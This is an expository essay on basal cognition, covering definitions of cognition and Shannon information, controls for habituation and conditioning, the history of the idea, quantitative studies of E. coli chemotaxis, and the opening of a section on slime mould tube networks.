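# Cognition as information processing in living things, from slime moulds to humans

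## The claim, its terms and its history

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with millions of nuclei and no neurons, and it can spread over up to 900 square centimetres. *Intelligence* (2000), a brief report in *Nature* by the biologist Toshiyuki Nakagaki and two colleagues, described how the slime mould joined two pieces of food in a maze by the shortest route.

Nakagaki's group concluded from the feat that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence", and Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, credits those words with starting the later research on slime mould behaviour. On the day the group's paper came out, NPR's *slime mould smarts* (2000) reported that slime mould experts thought the result "far from remarkable". A year later, in *Path finding by tube morphogenesis in an amoeboid organism* (2001), Nakagaki's group suggested that a simple mechanism,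 the interaction of rhythms inside the cell, might account for the feat.

The maze experiment has since become one piece of evidence for a much larger thesis, held by some biologists and philosophers, that organisms had cognition long before any of them had a nervous system. The thesis combines four claims. The first is that cognition is a process that goes on in an organism over time. The second is that this process is information processing, in which the organism takes in signals, keeps some trace of them, combines them and acts on the result. The third is that all living things do this, including bacteria. The fourth is that the best way to understand cognition, including human cognition, is to start with the simplest organisms and work upwards, as biologists do with respiration or heredity.

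People accept some of these claims while rejecting others. A psychologist who takes thinking to be computation over symbols agrees that cognition is information processing but denies that bacteria do the right kind. A neuroscientist may study signalling in bacteria to learn about nerve cells and have no opinion on whether bacteria are cognitive. Experiments can establish whether a slime mould's earlier encounters alter its later movements, but whether such a change counts as cognition also depends on a definition.

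The claim that all life is cognitive depends heavily on how cognition is defined. In *Basal cognition*, Lyon and Cheng (2023) give two definitions in terms of acquiring and using information, and observe that all life engages in cognition under both. Given those definitions, the conclusion requires little more than the fact that every organism responds to its surroundings, so the main question is whether the definitions are good. Saying that all living things "share" cognition is also ambiguous. They might have inherited it from a common ancestor (homology), or different lineages might have developed similar abilities separately (convergence). Lyon and Cheng largely favour inheritance, arguing that evolution tends to keep components that work.

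### Cognition, intelligence and experience

The working definition comes from the comparative psychologist Sara Shettleworth, who identifies cognition with the mechanisms by which animals take in information from their surroundings, process it, store it and act on it. It covers perception, learning, memory and decision making. Lyon (2015), in *The cognitive cell*, adopts this definition because comparative psychologists find it mostly uncontroversial, and she applies it to microbes, which Shettleworth may not have had in mind. Lyon and Cheng quote Shettleworth's 2013 wording, which has "processes" instead of "mechanisms". The difference matters because an organism still has a mechanism when it is idle, whereas a process exists only while it is happening.

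Pamela Lyon, a philosopher of biology and a persistent advocate of the broad view, also extends the definition. She defines biological cognition as the sensory and other information-processing mechanisms an organism has for becoming familiar with its surroundings, valuing them and dealing with them so as to survive, thrive and reproduce. This adds a purpose to the plain definition. A thermostat acquires information about a room and acts on it, but nothing in the room is good or bad for the thermostat, so it fits the plain definition better than the extended one.

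Lyon then lists eight capacities that she finds in well-studied bacteria and calls a basic cognitive toolkit: sensing, valence (treating a stimulus as attractive, repellent or neutral), behaviour, memory, learning, anticipation, signal integration (combining several signals into one decision), and communication. Each word has a broad sense that suits biology and a narrow one that suits humans. Lyon gives both senses, and some of her pairs are roughly as follows.

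| Capacity | Broad, biological sense | Narrow, human sense |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Keeping information for any length of time at all | Keeping information detached from the stimulus that caused it, whether as conscious recall or as skill |
| Learning | A change in behaviour that depends on experience | Classical conditioning; changing the rules that govern one's behaviour |
| Problem solving | Selecting a behaviour when many factors are in play and uncertainty is high | Rational decision-making and abstract thought |
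| Anticipation | Changing behaviour on a sign that something else is coming | Expectation from past experience, potentially conscious; planning |
| Communication | Any mechanism that starts a purposive interaction with others | Spoken or written symbols with meanings and a grammar |

Much of the argument about simple organisms is over whether to use words like "memory" and "learning" in a broad sense or in the narrower sense used for humans. A cell that compares the sugar around it now with the sugar around it a second ago has a memory only in the broad sense. Classical conditioning, the kind of learning that Pavlov studied in dogs, is learning in the narrower sense, so a good demonstration of it in a single cell would count for more than another case of behaviour that varies with experience.

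"Intelligence" is no more settled a term than "cognition". Lyon complains that both words mean whatever an investigator's intuitions make them mean. In 1990 the computer scientist Randall Beer, whom Lyon and Cheng quote at length, wrote that the essence of intelligence is adaptive behaviour, an agent's ability to adjust what it does from moment to moment as circumstances change. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* (2026), a theoretical paper on life as a spectrum of minds, defines intelligence as the ability to learn, solve problems and adapt, and cognition as the process of acquiring, transforming, storing and using information. Usually, then, cognition is the activity and intelligence is a capacity that shows in it. Nakagaki's "primitive intelligence" is looser than either definition.

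"Aneural" means having no nerve cells. The term covers bacteria, slime moulds, ciliates (single cells that swim by beating tiny hairs), plants, fungi and a few animals such as sponges. Lyon and Cheng trace the habit of denying that these organisms have cognition to Lamarck, who held in the early nineteenth century that nobody should ascribe a mental function to an organism whose nervous system is not complex enough for it.

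None of these definitions settles whether an organism has experiences, because an observer can tell from outside that a cell stores and uses information without learning whether it feels anything. Lyon and Keijzer (2007), in *The Human Stain*, grant that theories which ground cognition in sensing and moving need not imply any experience. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* uses words such as "awareness" for single cells to mean graded responsiveness, without implying human-like feeling.

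### Information in bits, and what processing adds

The word "information" has an exact meaning that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave it while he was working for a telephone company. It is the amount by which learning something reduces uncertainty. If a variable X takes its possible values with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty about it is

H(X) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

and the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an uncertainty of 1 bit. A fair die has log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, and Jost (2020), in *Biological information*, points out that the sum comes out the same in stages: learning whether the number is above three gives 1 bit, and learning which of the remaining three numbers it is gives the other 1.58.

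To say how much one thing tells about another, one subtracts the uncertainty that remains from the uncertainty there was at the start:

MI(X:Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

This quantity is the mutual information. Suppose food is equally likely to be on a cell's left or right, and the state of a receptor matches the side of the food nine times out of ten. Without the receptor's state, the uncertainty about the food is 1 bit. Knowing the state leaves a 90–10 uncertainty, which is about 0.47 bits by the formula, so the receptor carries about 0.53 bits of information about the food. If it always matched, it would carry the full bit, and if it matched half the time, it would carry none.

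This measure does not take meaning into account. Jost explains that a random string of letters contains more Shannon information than an English sentence of the same length, because grammar and spelling make the English partly predictable. The measure is also symmetrical, so the position of the food carries as much information about the receptor as the receptor does about the food. Information in this sense is therefore very common. A stone's temperature carries information about whether the sun has been shining on it, but nobody calls the stone cognitive.

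Jost distinguishes processing information from transmitting it. The aim of transmission is for everything sent to arrive, while processing combines inputs to produce an output and loses some of the information in them. Suppose a cell extends itself only where it detects both food and moisture, and each is present half the time, independently of the other. The inputs carry two bits of information, but the cell extends in one case out of four, so its output carries only about 0.81 bits. An observer who sees the cell stay put cannot tell whether food, moisture or both were missing.

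In a second arrangement, a cell changes course only when its present reading of some chemical, high or low, differs from its reading a moment ago. Suppose that the two readings are independent and equally likely to be high or low. Either reading alone then carries 0 bits about whether the cell will turn, but both together carry 1 bit, which is enough to determine whether it turns. Jost calls this complementary information because it exists only in the combination, and engineers know the function as "exclusive or". To compute it, a cell must keep some trace of the earlier reading inside it until the later one arrives. This supports Lyon's argument that an organism without memory could not detect change at all.

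In the sense the thesis requires, information processing means changes inside a system that depend on a signal, combine it with other or earlier signals, and alter what the system does. Organisms meet this definition, unlike the warm stone. A few transistors also meet it, which is one reason critics doubt that information processing is enough for cognition. Jost warns biologists that transmission and processing, which are clearly distinct in computer science, are much harder to tell apart in a living cell.

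### Habituation, associative learning and their controls

Experimenters have disputed learning more than any other capacity. In *Reconsidering the evidence for learning in single cells*, Gershman, Balbi and colleagues (2021) first define it broadly as any persistent and adaptive change in behaviour as a function of experience. They acknowledge that this includes too much, because growing up and shifts in motivation, such as hunger, also change behaviour. Most experiments therefore test for one of two narrower kinds of learning, though other processes are known to mimic each.

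Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. A snail that withdraws into its shell at a tap withdraws less at the tenth tap than at the first. That could be learning, but the snail's muscles might also be tired, or its sense organs might have become less sensitive. Abramson and Chicas-Mosier (2016), in *Learning in Plants*, require an experimenter to exclude both before calling it habituation. One check is to apply a different stimulus. If the animal responds to that at full strength, its muscles are not exhausted, although the receptors for the original stimulus may still have become less sensitive. A stronger check is dishabituation, in which the experimenter applies one strong, novel stimulus and then returns to the old one. If the old response comes back, the animal could evidently still sense the stimulus and still move. Intensity provides another clue, because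 habituation is faster with weak stimuli, whereas one would expect muscles to tire faster with strong ones. Recovery after a rest, which people often cite, is much weaker evidence because rest also relieves fatigue.

Associative learning is a change in behaviour caused by two events occurring together. Pavlov's dog heard a bell before food arrived and eventually salivated at the bell alone. The food is called the unconditioned stimulus because it causes salivation without training. The bell is the conditioned stimulus, and salivating at the bell is the conditioned response. To show that an organism has learned an association, an experimenter has to show that the change doesn't occur when the organism experiences only one of the events, or both events unpaired.

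That takes several comparison groups. An untrained group shows the effects of time and handling. A group that meets only the cue shows whether familiarity with it is enough to change the response. Food or an electric shock may also make an organism more responsive to everything, including the cue, which psychologists call sensitization or, in a related form, pseudo-conditioning. To test for this, another group gets the same number of cues and shocks, but at unrelated times. Such controls are easy to leave out. *Molecular circuits for associative learning in single-celled organisms*, a theoretical paper on how chemistry inside one cell could support conditioning, notes that an experiment pairing vibration with shock in the ciliate *Paramecium caudatum* had not ruled out sensitization or pseudo-conditioning.

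Simple attraction is harder to distinguish from learning. In the 1950s the psychologist Beatrice Gelber repeatedly dipped a wire coated with bacteria, which paramecia eat, into a culture of them, and reported that they later clung to a clean wire. As controls, she used an untrained group and a group exposed only to the bare wire. According to *Integrative Neuroscience of Paramecium, a “Swimming Neuron”*, critics objected that the baited wire leaves bacteria in the fluid, so the animals may have been heading for leftover food without having learned anything about wires. Neither control rules this out, because neither group had bacteria in its water from a baited wire.

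### From Binet to basal cognition

The idea that microbes have something like a mental life is as old as experimental psychology. In the late 1880s Alfred Binet, the French psychologist best known for his intelligence test, published *The Psychic Life of Micro-Organisms*, and at about the same time Max Verworn published a German volume of experiments on single-celled organisms. The American zoologist Herbert Spencer Jennings made the strongest case for the idea in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms*. His opponent, the physiologist Jacques Loeb, explained the movements of simple creatures as tropisms, which are fixed reactions to light, gravity or chemicals, such as a leaf turning to the sun. Jennings answered with cases in which the same cell came to respond differently to the same stimulus. He reasoned that something inside the cell must have changed, and argued that the change was not fatigue.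 Most of the present dispute was already there in that exchange. Margaret Washburn's textbook *The Animal Mind*, first published in 1908, begins with the amoeba.

Psychology then stopped studying microbes, which Lyon and Cheng blame on behaviourism and the poor imaging of the day. Cognition came back into favour with the computer in the second half of the twentieth century, and the cognitive psychologists of the 1960s adopted the language of information processing. A stronger view grew up among them, which Lyon and Keijzer call ultra-cognitivism, that thinking is the manipulation of language-like symbols according to formal rules, whatever material does the manipulating. The information-processing definition of cognition fitted bacteria rather well, and in the late 1960s microbiologists were just beginning the systematic study of bacterial chemotaxis, the movement of bacteria up or down a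 chemical gradient. But when the biochemist Daniel Koshland proposed bacteria as models of behaviour and even of nerve cells in 1980, hardly anyone in cognitive science took up the suggestion.

The Chilean neurobiologist Humberto Maturana had by then reached the broad view from another direction. In a 1970 research report, *Biology of Cognition*, and in later work with his student Francisco Varela, he argued that a living system is cognitive because it continually produces and maintains itself. This claim is broader than Shettleworth's definition alone would support, because it ties cognition to being alive and does not mention storing information.

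Lyon named the two traditions. In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), she calls an inquiry anthropogenic if it takes human cognition as the model and works down to a general concept, and biogenic if it starts from the facts of biology and works up to the human case. The distinction concerns method, so someone who starts with bacteria may still conclude that only animals with brains are cognitive. Lyon and Keijzer stress that the two approaches are ideally complementary.

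Lyon argues for starting from biology by analogy with other functions. People must first have taken an interest in respiration because humans die when they stop breathing, but physiologists went on to study its chemistry instead of measuring every organism against human breath. They found that the oxidation of one molecule, NADH, underlies respiration in cells everywhere. On this view, only psychology still calibrates its findings against a single species. Lyon and Keijzer also present the case for starting from humans. Humans are the only creatures that everyone agrees are cognitive, and people coined words like "memory" and "perception" for their own experience, so anyone who finds memory in a bacterium is already generalizing from the human case. This counts somewhat against Lyon's toolkit, because most of its headings come from psychology. But it does not show that the human versions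 of these capacities are typical, and Lyon and Keijzer's imaginary defender of the human starting point concedes that they may be quite atypical.

The term "basal cognition" in its present use dates from a workshop that Lyon and the philosopher Fred Keijzer organized in June 2018 at the Konrad Lorenz Institute in Austria. The workshop led to two theme issues of the *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B* in 2021, the first on bacteria and other single cells, the second on plants and on animals with and without nervous systems. In the introduction, *Reframing cognition* (2021), Lyon, Keijzer and two biologists, Detlev Arendt and Michael Levin, offer a working definition of cognition because, they say, no existing one reflected its biological basis. They also propose that researchers study each capacity in the toolkit more or less independently. Lyon and Cheng describe basal cognition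 as a method, "not a kind of cognition", but they go further in their essay and conclude that cognition belongs to all life.

Fábregas-Tejeda and Sims (2025), who are sympathetic to the programme, list the main doubts about it in *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary*: that what is called learning in organisms without neurons may have little in common with what psychologists study, that a mathematical model can fit both a cell and an animal without showing that the two are related, and that cognition may require mental states of a kind no bacterium has. They expect the search for shared mechanisms to become ordinary comparative science and doubt it will overturn the study of the mind.

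Lyon and Cheng think it embarrassing that a science with such a long history cannot say which forms of life are cognitive. Allen (2017), in *On (not) defining cognition*, disagrees, since biologists manage well without a definition of life. If Allen is right, what matters is what particular organisms do and how they do it, and even those who want a definition need the same details to test it. Three questions help to bring out these details. What does the organism detect, and what trace of it stays in the body? Does what it detected change its later behaviour, when the experimenter has ruled out fatigue, blunted sensing and leftover food? Could something simpler, such as fluid settling into the widest channel, produce the same behaviour?

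## How the bacterium E. coli steers towards food

Researchers can answer these questions most fully for *Escherichia coli*, a rod-shaped bacterium that lives in the gut. Biologists know the proteins that connect its sensors to its propellers, and physicists have measured how long its memory lasts and how many bits of information it obtains each second. People who disagree over whether this bacterium is cognitive therefore mostly agree on what happens inside it.

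### Runs, tumbles and methyl groups

The cell swims with about six flagella, stiff filaments that work like propellers. When the motors at their bases turn counterclockwise, the filaments push together and the cell swims roughly straight for up to a few seconds. Biologists call this a run. When the motors turn clockwise, the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second and then swims off in a new direction, on average 60 degrees from the old one. These figures come from *Principles of Minimal Cognition* (Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken, 2006), a philosophical paper that uses *E. coli* as its case study.

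In uniform water the result is a random walk. In a gradient of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate, the cell tumbles less often while the concentration around it is rising. Its runs towards the source therefore last longer than its runs away from it, and over many runs it drifts towards higher concentrations. Each new heading is random, and the attractant affects only how long the cell keeps to it.

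A larger cell, such as an amoeba, can compare the concentration at its front with that at its back. *E. coli* is too small for this. As Endres (2026) explains in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, the random jostling of water molecules turns the bacterium round before it could detect a reliable difference between its two ends. It has to compare concentrations along a run instead, which requires memory.

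Each cell has roughly 8,000 to 10,000 receptor proteins, most of them in dense clusters at its ends. The receptors hold an enzyme called CheA on the inner side of the membrane. CheA is a kinase, meaning that it attaches phosphate groups to proteins. When no attractant is bound to the receptors, CheA is active and passes phosphate to a small protein called CheY. CheY with phosphate diffuses to the motors, and the more of it binds there, the more likely a motor is to turn clockwise. Another protein, CheZ, keeps removing the phosphate, so the amount of this tumble signal closely follows CheA's activity. When attractant binds, CheA becomes less active within about a twentieth of a second, the tumble signal fades and the cell continues its run.

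Receptors in a cluster influence one another, which amplifies small changes. *Bacterial sensors poised at criticality* (2026) describes clusters that switch spontaneously between active and inactive states near a critical point, where a small stimulus can switch many receptors at once. Variation among the receptors lets the cell amplify strongly and still respond quickly.

A slower reaction on the receptors keeps the cell responsive when attractant stays plentiful. Without it, a cell in a rich broth would keep its kinases suppressed, hardly ever tumble, and have little room to respond to further improvement. An enzyme called CheR adds methyl groups (a carbon atom with three hydrogens) to the receptors, and another, CheB, removes them. Methyl groups push a receptor back towards its active state. CheB works faster when CheA is active, because CheA gives phosphate to CheB as well as to CheY.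 So when attractant has suppressed the kinases, methyl groups accumulate until activity recovers, and when the kinases are too active, methyl groups come off until activity falls.

Attractant binding changes the activity of the kinase CheA within milliseconds, while methylation takes seconds to minutes to adjust. The methyl groups therefore reflect the attractant concentration a few seconds ago, and the bound attractant reflects the concentration now. CheA's activity depends on the difference between the two, which lets the cell compare the present with the recent past.

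### One step up in concentration

The simplest equation for this adaptation is

dm/dt = k(a₀ − a)

where m is the methylation level, a is the current activity of the kinases, a₀ is their resting activity and k sets the speed. The concentration does not appear in it. Methylation stops changing only when a equals a₀, so at any steady concentration, high or low, activity returns to the same resting level. Engineers call this integral feedback, because m adds up all the past gaps between a₀ and a. Cruise control in a car uses the same principle to hold its speed on a hill.

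To follow an example through, one also has to say how activity depends on concentration and methylation. For small changes a simple form is enough:

a = a₀ + bm − G ln(c/c₀)

Here c₀ is the concentration before the change, c is the concentration now, m is the methylation gained since the change, and b and G are constants. The formula uses a logarithm because the cell responds to proportional changes. Over a wide range of concentrations, a rise from 100 to 110 units has the same effect as a rise from 200 to 220.

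Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, raised the concentration by 10%, held it there, and found a gain G of 1.73 and a recovery time of 9.9 seconds. Since ln 1.1 is about 0.095, activity drops at once by 1.73 × 0.095, or about 0.165, on a scale from 0 (kinases off) to 1 (kinases fully on), and the cell tumbles less. Because a is below a₀, methylation rises, and the gap between a and a₀ shrinks by the same proportion every second. It is about 0.10 after five seconds, 0.06 after ten seconds, and less than 0.01 after half a minute.

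By then the kinases are as active as they were before the step. The change still shows in the methylation level, which has risen by (G/b) ln 1.1 and stays there as long as the new concentration lasts. If the concentration falls back, activity rises above its resting level by the same 0.165, the cell tumbles more often, and the extra methyl groups come off. This is the only memory chemotaxis needs, and it fades over about ten seconds.

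### Measuring the information a cell obtains

Mattingly and colleagues asked how many bits of information a swimming cell gets about whether the food concentration is rising, and whether this amount limits how fast the cell can move up the gradient. They defined the signal as the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration changes along the cell's path.

Ordinary mutual information would give the wrong answer here because a swimming cell causes the changes it senses. Even a cell with no receptors would show a correlation between its movements and the concentration around it, because swimming up the gradient takes it to richer water. The group therefore used transfer entropy, a directed measure of how much the signal's past helps predict what the cell does next, beyond what the cell's own past predicts. It is zero for a cell that does not respond to the signal.

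The group tracked cells swimming in a uniform solution of methyl-aspartate, a chemical relative of aspartate, and collected about 10,000 seconds of tracks from typical cells. They used these tracks to calculate the changes in concentration that a typical cell would meet in a gradient of any steepness. They then stuck other cells to glass in a narrow channel, so that the cells' responses could not alter what they sensed next. Fluorescent labels on the proteins CheY and CheZ exchange energy when the two are together, which let the group measure kinase activity in single cells. The group measured the responses of 442 cells to ten small rises and ten small falls in concentration, and measured how much activity fluctuated at constant concentration in 262 cells.

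Internal noise is large compared with the signal. In a gradient where the logarithm of concentration rises by 0.1 per millimetre, a cell that swims straight uphill for one second at about 23 micrometres per second meets a 0.23% rise in concentration. At the measured gain, this lowers kinase activity by about 0.004. The measured noise typically shifts activity by about 0.04 in the same second, so the cell gets very little information from a single run.

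Mattingly and colleagues calculated an information rate of 0.22 × g² bits per second, where g is the gradient's steepness per millimetre. In their steepest gradient, 0.4 per millimetre, the rate was about 0.035 bits per second, and in most of the others it was less than 0.02. A receptor that matched the side the food was on 56 times in 100 would carry about 0.01 bits, so these cells are close to guessing. To know for certain before each tumble whether conditions are improving, a cell would need one bit per run, or about one bit per second.

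The group then derived the greatest speed at which any cell that runs and tumbles could climb with a given information rate I:

v/v₀ ≤ F √(ln 2 · I / 12D)

Here v is the speed of drift up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, and D measures how quickly random jostling turns the cell. F depends on how often the cell tumbles and how far it turns, and is 0.53 for the typical cell. Because of the square root, a cell needs four times the information to climb twice as fast. With only a hundredth of a bit per second, it can climb at about 6% of its swimming speed.

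Finally, the group tracked cells in real gradients, for more than 100,000 seconds in each, and compared their drift with this maximum. In a gradient of 0.4 per millimetre, the cells drifted at about 1.7 micrometres per second, or 7.6% of their swimming speed, while the formula gives a maximum of 11 or 12%. Across all the gradients, they reached 66% of the maximum, plus or minus 5%.

The ceiling on drift speed is a theoretical result, and the estimate of the information rate combines measurements on swimming cells with measurements on immobilized ones. But the drift speeds were observed directly, and they would be unlikely to fall so close to the ceiling if information did not matter. Cells that wasted much of the information their kinases picked up would have drifted much more slowly. *Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* (2025) reaches a compatible result from the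 other end of the pathway, at the motors. One cell has several motors that respond to the same internal signal, so comparing them gives a lower bound on how much information reaches them. In weak gradients, the motors did not significantly restrict the flow of information.

In *E. coli*, unlike in the sun-warmed stone, the amount of information limits how well the cell can steer towards food, which matters to its survival. The word "information" is therefore less empty when applied to bacteria than critics sometimes suggest, though the same would be true of a machine that followed a gradient.

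### Why the cell gets so little

For nearly fifty years biophysicists could explain the low rate by the random arrival of attractant molecules at the cell. In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell pointed out that this randomness would leave even a perfect counter uncertain about the concentration, and they argued that bacteria work close to this limit on accuracy. A rough calculation makes the idea plausible. With aspartate at one micromole per litre, about 120,000 molecules a second reach a receptor cluster. Such a count varies randomly by about 350, or 0.3%, which is more than the 0.23% rise in concentration that a cell meets in a second of swimming up the gradient above.

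Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested this by calculating how much an ideal cell could learn from the arrivals alone. For shallow gradients the limiting rate is approximately γ/4τ, with

γ = 2r₀g²σ²τ³

where r₀ is the number of arrivals per second, σ is the typical speed along the gradient and τ is the time for which a cell roughly keeps its heading. Steeper gradients, faster swimming and more molecules all raise the limit, and longer runs raise it a good deal, because the cell can average over more arrivals. The group repeated the recordings of stuck cells with aspartate at 0.1, 1 and 10 micromoles per litre, and calculated how well anyone could infer the present rate of change from the kinases' activity.

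In shallow gradients, the kinases carried about a hundred times less information than the arriving molecules. This ratio peaked at 1.4%, at a concentration near one micromole per litre. It rose to about 10% in the steepest gradient, where the signal is so strong that even a poor sensor does fairly well. The group estimated that the top 5% of cells come about five times closer to the limit, still well short of it. The noise in the kinases is far larger than random arrivals could cause, so the shortfall arises inside the cell.

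This result is compatible with the 66% found in the earlier study. The cell makes good use of the information its kinases obtain, but they obtain only a small part of what is available outside. Speed scales with the square root of information, so a hundredfold shortfall makes the cell about ten times slower. In simulations, ideal cells climbed much faster than *E. coli*.

Mattingly and colleagues argue that a cell can be wrong nearly half the time and still drift up a gradient, because its progress adds up over many runs. Their simulated cells climbed a gradient in which γ was 0.15. Berg and Purcell's condition, which assumes that a cell must judge correctly within a single run, requires γ to be more than 5.

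*Nature Physics* published the study in January 2026 with the same main claim but a new title, *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals*. The open question now is what causes the noise. Using earlier recordings, reported in *Phenotypic diversity and temporal variability in a bacterial signaling network*, Keegstra and Kamino (2017) traced it to the enzymes that add and remove methyl groups and to the clusters of receptors and kinases. The cell's memory is therefore one source of the noise. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that clusters which amplify weak signals may add noise as a side effect. They also point out that natural selection may have favoured other abilities, such as staying at a peak, or that a better sensor might use more energy than its benefits justify.

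Endres doubts that the lost information leaves the cell any worse off. Endres's later paper, *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), models a cell that adjusts the length of its runs with random errors. Some runs come out too long and others too short, but the errors cancel, so the average drift in a shallow gradient depends on the gradient's steepness and the cell's sensitivity, not on the noise. An amoeba that estimates the direction of the source lacks this protection, because an error sends it the wrong way.

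The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Endres keeps the cell's sensitivity fixed. A cell with less noisy kinases could be more sensitive before its motors began to respond to noise, and the ideal cells in the simulations are fast because they have a better signal to act on. Das and ten Wolde (2026) make the trade-off explicit in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*. In their theory, climbing speed in a shallow gradient depends on the product of the square roots of two amounts of information. The first passes from the surroundings to the internal signal, and the second passes from that signal, through the cell's movement, to what the cell senses next. Their simulations of *E. coli* matched the predicted speeds without any adjustable parameters. When they made the motors respond too strongly, the speed fell again.

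### Minimal cognition or feedback control

Van Duijn, Keijzer and Franken argue that chemotaxis is the simplest real case of cognition. They want a criterion narrower than life. If every living thing is cognitive because it maintains itself, as Maturana and Varela held, then calling something cognitive adds nothing to calling it alive, and the concept cannot distinguish a rabbit from a carrot. But they also reject the view of the philosopher Alvaro Moreno and his collaborators, who held that cognition requires a nervous system and described bacterial swimming as one more modification of the bacteria's metabolism.

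Van Duijn and colleagues reply by comparing two things that *E. coli* does. The cell normally lives on glucose. When glucose runs low and lactose is plentiful, a set of genes called the *lac* operon becomes active, and the cell makes the enzymes it needs to digest lactose. Here the cell responds usefully to what it detects by changing its own chemistry, whereas in chemotaxis it responds by moving. Swimming to better food is not itself a metabolic reaction, but it improves the conditions for all the cell's metabolic reactions. Van Duijn and colleagues call this sensorimotor coordination, meaning that sensing guides movement and movement changes what the organism senses, and they take it to be the minimal form of cognition.

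The *lac* operon also has a fair claim to be cognitive under the definition that Lyon borrows from Shettleworth, since it acquires information and acts on it. But by van Duijn's criterion, a bacterium that could not move and only switched genes on and off would not be cognitive, however many signals it combined. The criterion also requires a body that produces and maintains itself. Without that condition, it would include odd cases such as oil drops that find the shortest way through a maze by following a chemical gradient, which Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern describe in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*.

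Lyon agrees about bacteria but doubts that metabolism and cognition can be separated so sharply. Even in humans, the immune system plays a part in normal memory, and psychological stress alters metabolism. These links weaken the *lac* operon contrast as a boundary between two kinds of process, but they do less to weaken the more modest claim that movement gives an organism opportunities that chemistry alone does not.

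Brancazio and colleagues report a stronger objection from Barandiaran and Moreno, who hold that bacteria are only cognitive-like. In their view, a cognitive system must be able to reorganize itself and build new patterns of behaviour, which requires a nervous system. The adaptation equation makes this objection exact, because experience changes m but never k, a₀, b or G, or the rule that connects them. The cell is a feedback controller with a ten-second memory, and it responds to its thousandth gradient by the same rule as to its first. Van Duijn and colleagues quote the engineers' description with approval, so they would have to say that such a controller, in a living body that moves, is enough for cognition.

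Adaptation makes a cell's response fade while the stimulus continues, but it does not count as habituation because methylation acts on the receptors and so changes the cell's sensing. Chemotaxis easily qualifies as learning in Lyon's broad sense, but by psychologists' stricter standards it shows memory without learning.

Experiments could test whether the controller's rule is really fixed. If it is, two cells with the same methylation level in the same surroundings should behave alike, whatever happened to them before. An experimenter could expose groups of cells to different histories, let them recover for some minutes at one concentration, and then apply the same small change in concentration to each group. A difference between the groups would show that the cells had kept some trace of their past other than methylation. That difference might still have an ordinary cause, such as different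 numbers of receptors in cells grown in different broths.

Evidence of learning would require an experiment in which some cells meet a neutral chemical just before a food, while others meet both equally often but at unrelated times. If only cells in the first group later lengthened their runs in response to the chemical alone, a fixed controller could not explain the difference. The recordings described above were not designed to test this. Mattingly and colleagues gave each cell ten rises and ten falls but analysed the averages, which cannot show whether the tenth response differed from the first.

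A negative result would not refute van Duijn and colleagues, because they never made learning a requirement. They and Barandiaran and Moreno could agree on the outcome of every such experiment and still disagree over whether guided movement is enough for cognition. The philosopher Fred Adams would deny that it is for a different reason, that processing information does not amount to having thoughts about anything. Evidence can count for or against van Duijn's criterion by showing whether it groups together things that belong together. The case for the criterion rests on the claim that, as larger organisms evolved, they expanded the same kind of coordination that bacteria have. Biologists can investigate that claim, but the definition itself can only be more or less useful.

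### Anticipation in one cell or in a lineage

Lyon's toolkit also includes anticipation, but the best-known cases in *E. coli* involve genes rather than steering. As it passes through the gut, the bacterium usually meets lactose before maltose, another sugar. Amir Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found that lactose also switches on genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on those for lactose. Cells exposed to lactose first did better when maltose followed.

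Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues reported a similar pattern a year earlier, in *Predictive behavior within microbial genetic networks* (2008). A bacterium warms up when it enters a mammal's mouth and runs short of oxygen soon afterwards, in the gut. In *E. coli*, warming alone changes gene activity in much the same way as a lack of oxygen does.

Both groups compared this with conditioning. But Pavlov's dog learned about the bell during its own life, whereas a bacterium inherits its response to lactose and has it even if it has never met maltose. Mitchell and colleagues showed this by letting *E. coli* evolve for hundreds of generations with lactose and no maltose, after which the link between the two sugars disappeared. In the experiments of Tagkopoulos and colleagues, the link between warmth and low oxygen weakened in fewer than a hundred generations when the pairing no longer held. That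 is quick for evolution, but each cell exists for only one generation before it divides, so mutation and selection changed the lineage without any individual cell needing to learn.

The claims of anticipation are sound if the word means a response that prepares a cell for what usually comes next. Lyon's definition allows this because it does not specify where the prediction comes from. The human sense she gives, expectation from past experience, fits only if the experience can belong to the cell's ancestors. Van Duijn's criterion excludes these cases because they involve the same kind of gene switching as the *lac* operon. To show that a single cell had learned to anticipate, an experimenter would have to present a sequence of conditions that the species had never met and find the response in cells that had not yet divided, so that selection could not have acted.

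## Slime mould networks: solving a maze or settling into the cheapest shape

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* can store a record of its past in the shape of its body, whereas *E. coli* stores its brief record as methyl groups on its receptors. During the slime mould's feeding stage, when it is called a plasmodium, a network of tubes runs through the cell. A tube widens when a lot of fluid flows through it and shrinks when little does. Most researchers who have modelled the maze experiment think this is how the plasmodium comes to join two pieces of food by the shortest route. They disagree about whether the cell has solved a problem or has simply settled into the shape that takes the least energy to run, and some see no conflict between the two descriptions.

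### How the plasmodium moves

A plasmodium creeps forward with a dense, fan-shaped front and leaves a network of tubes behind it. It can cover five centimetres in an hour, according to Reid, and a fragment of it will reorganize into a complete plasmodium within minutes. *Bottom-up robust modeling for the foraging behavior of Physarum polycephalum* (2024) describes the cell's interior as a stiff, sponge-like gel and a fluid called sol that flows through channels in the gel. The gel is full of actin and myosin, the proteins that contract human muscle.

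The fibres in the gel contract and relax about once every two minutes. When one part of the cell contracts, it squeezes sol along the tubes into other parts, and when those contract, the sol flows back. Biologists call this shuttle streaming. The sol can move as fast as a millimetre per second, but it keeps reversing direction, so the cell moves forward only because slightly more sol flows one way than the other.

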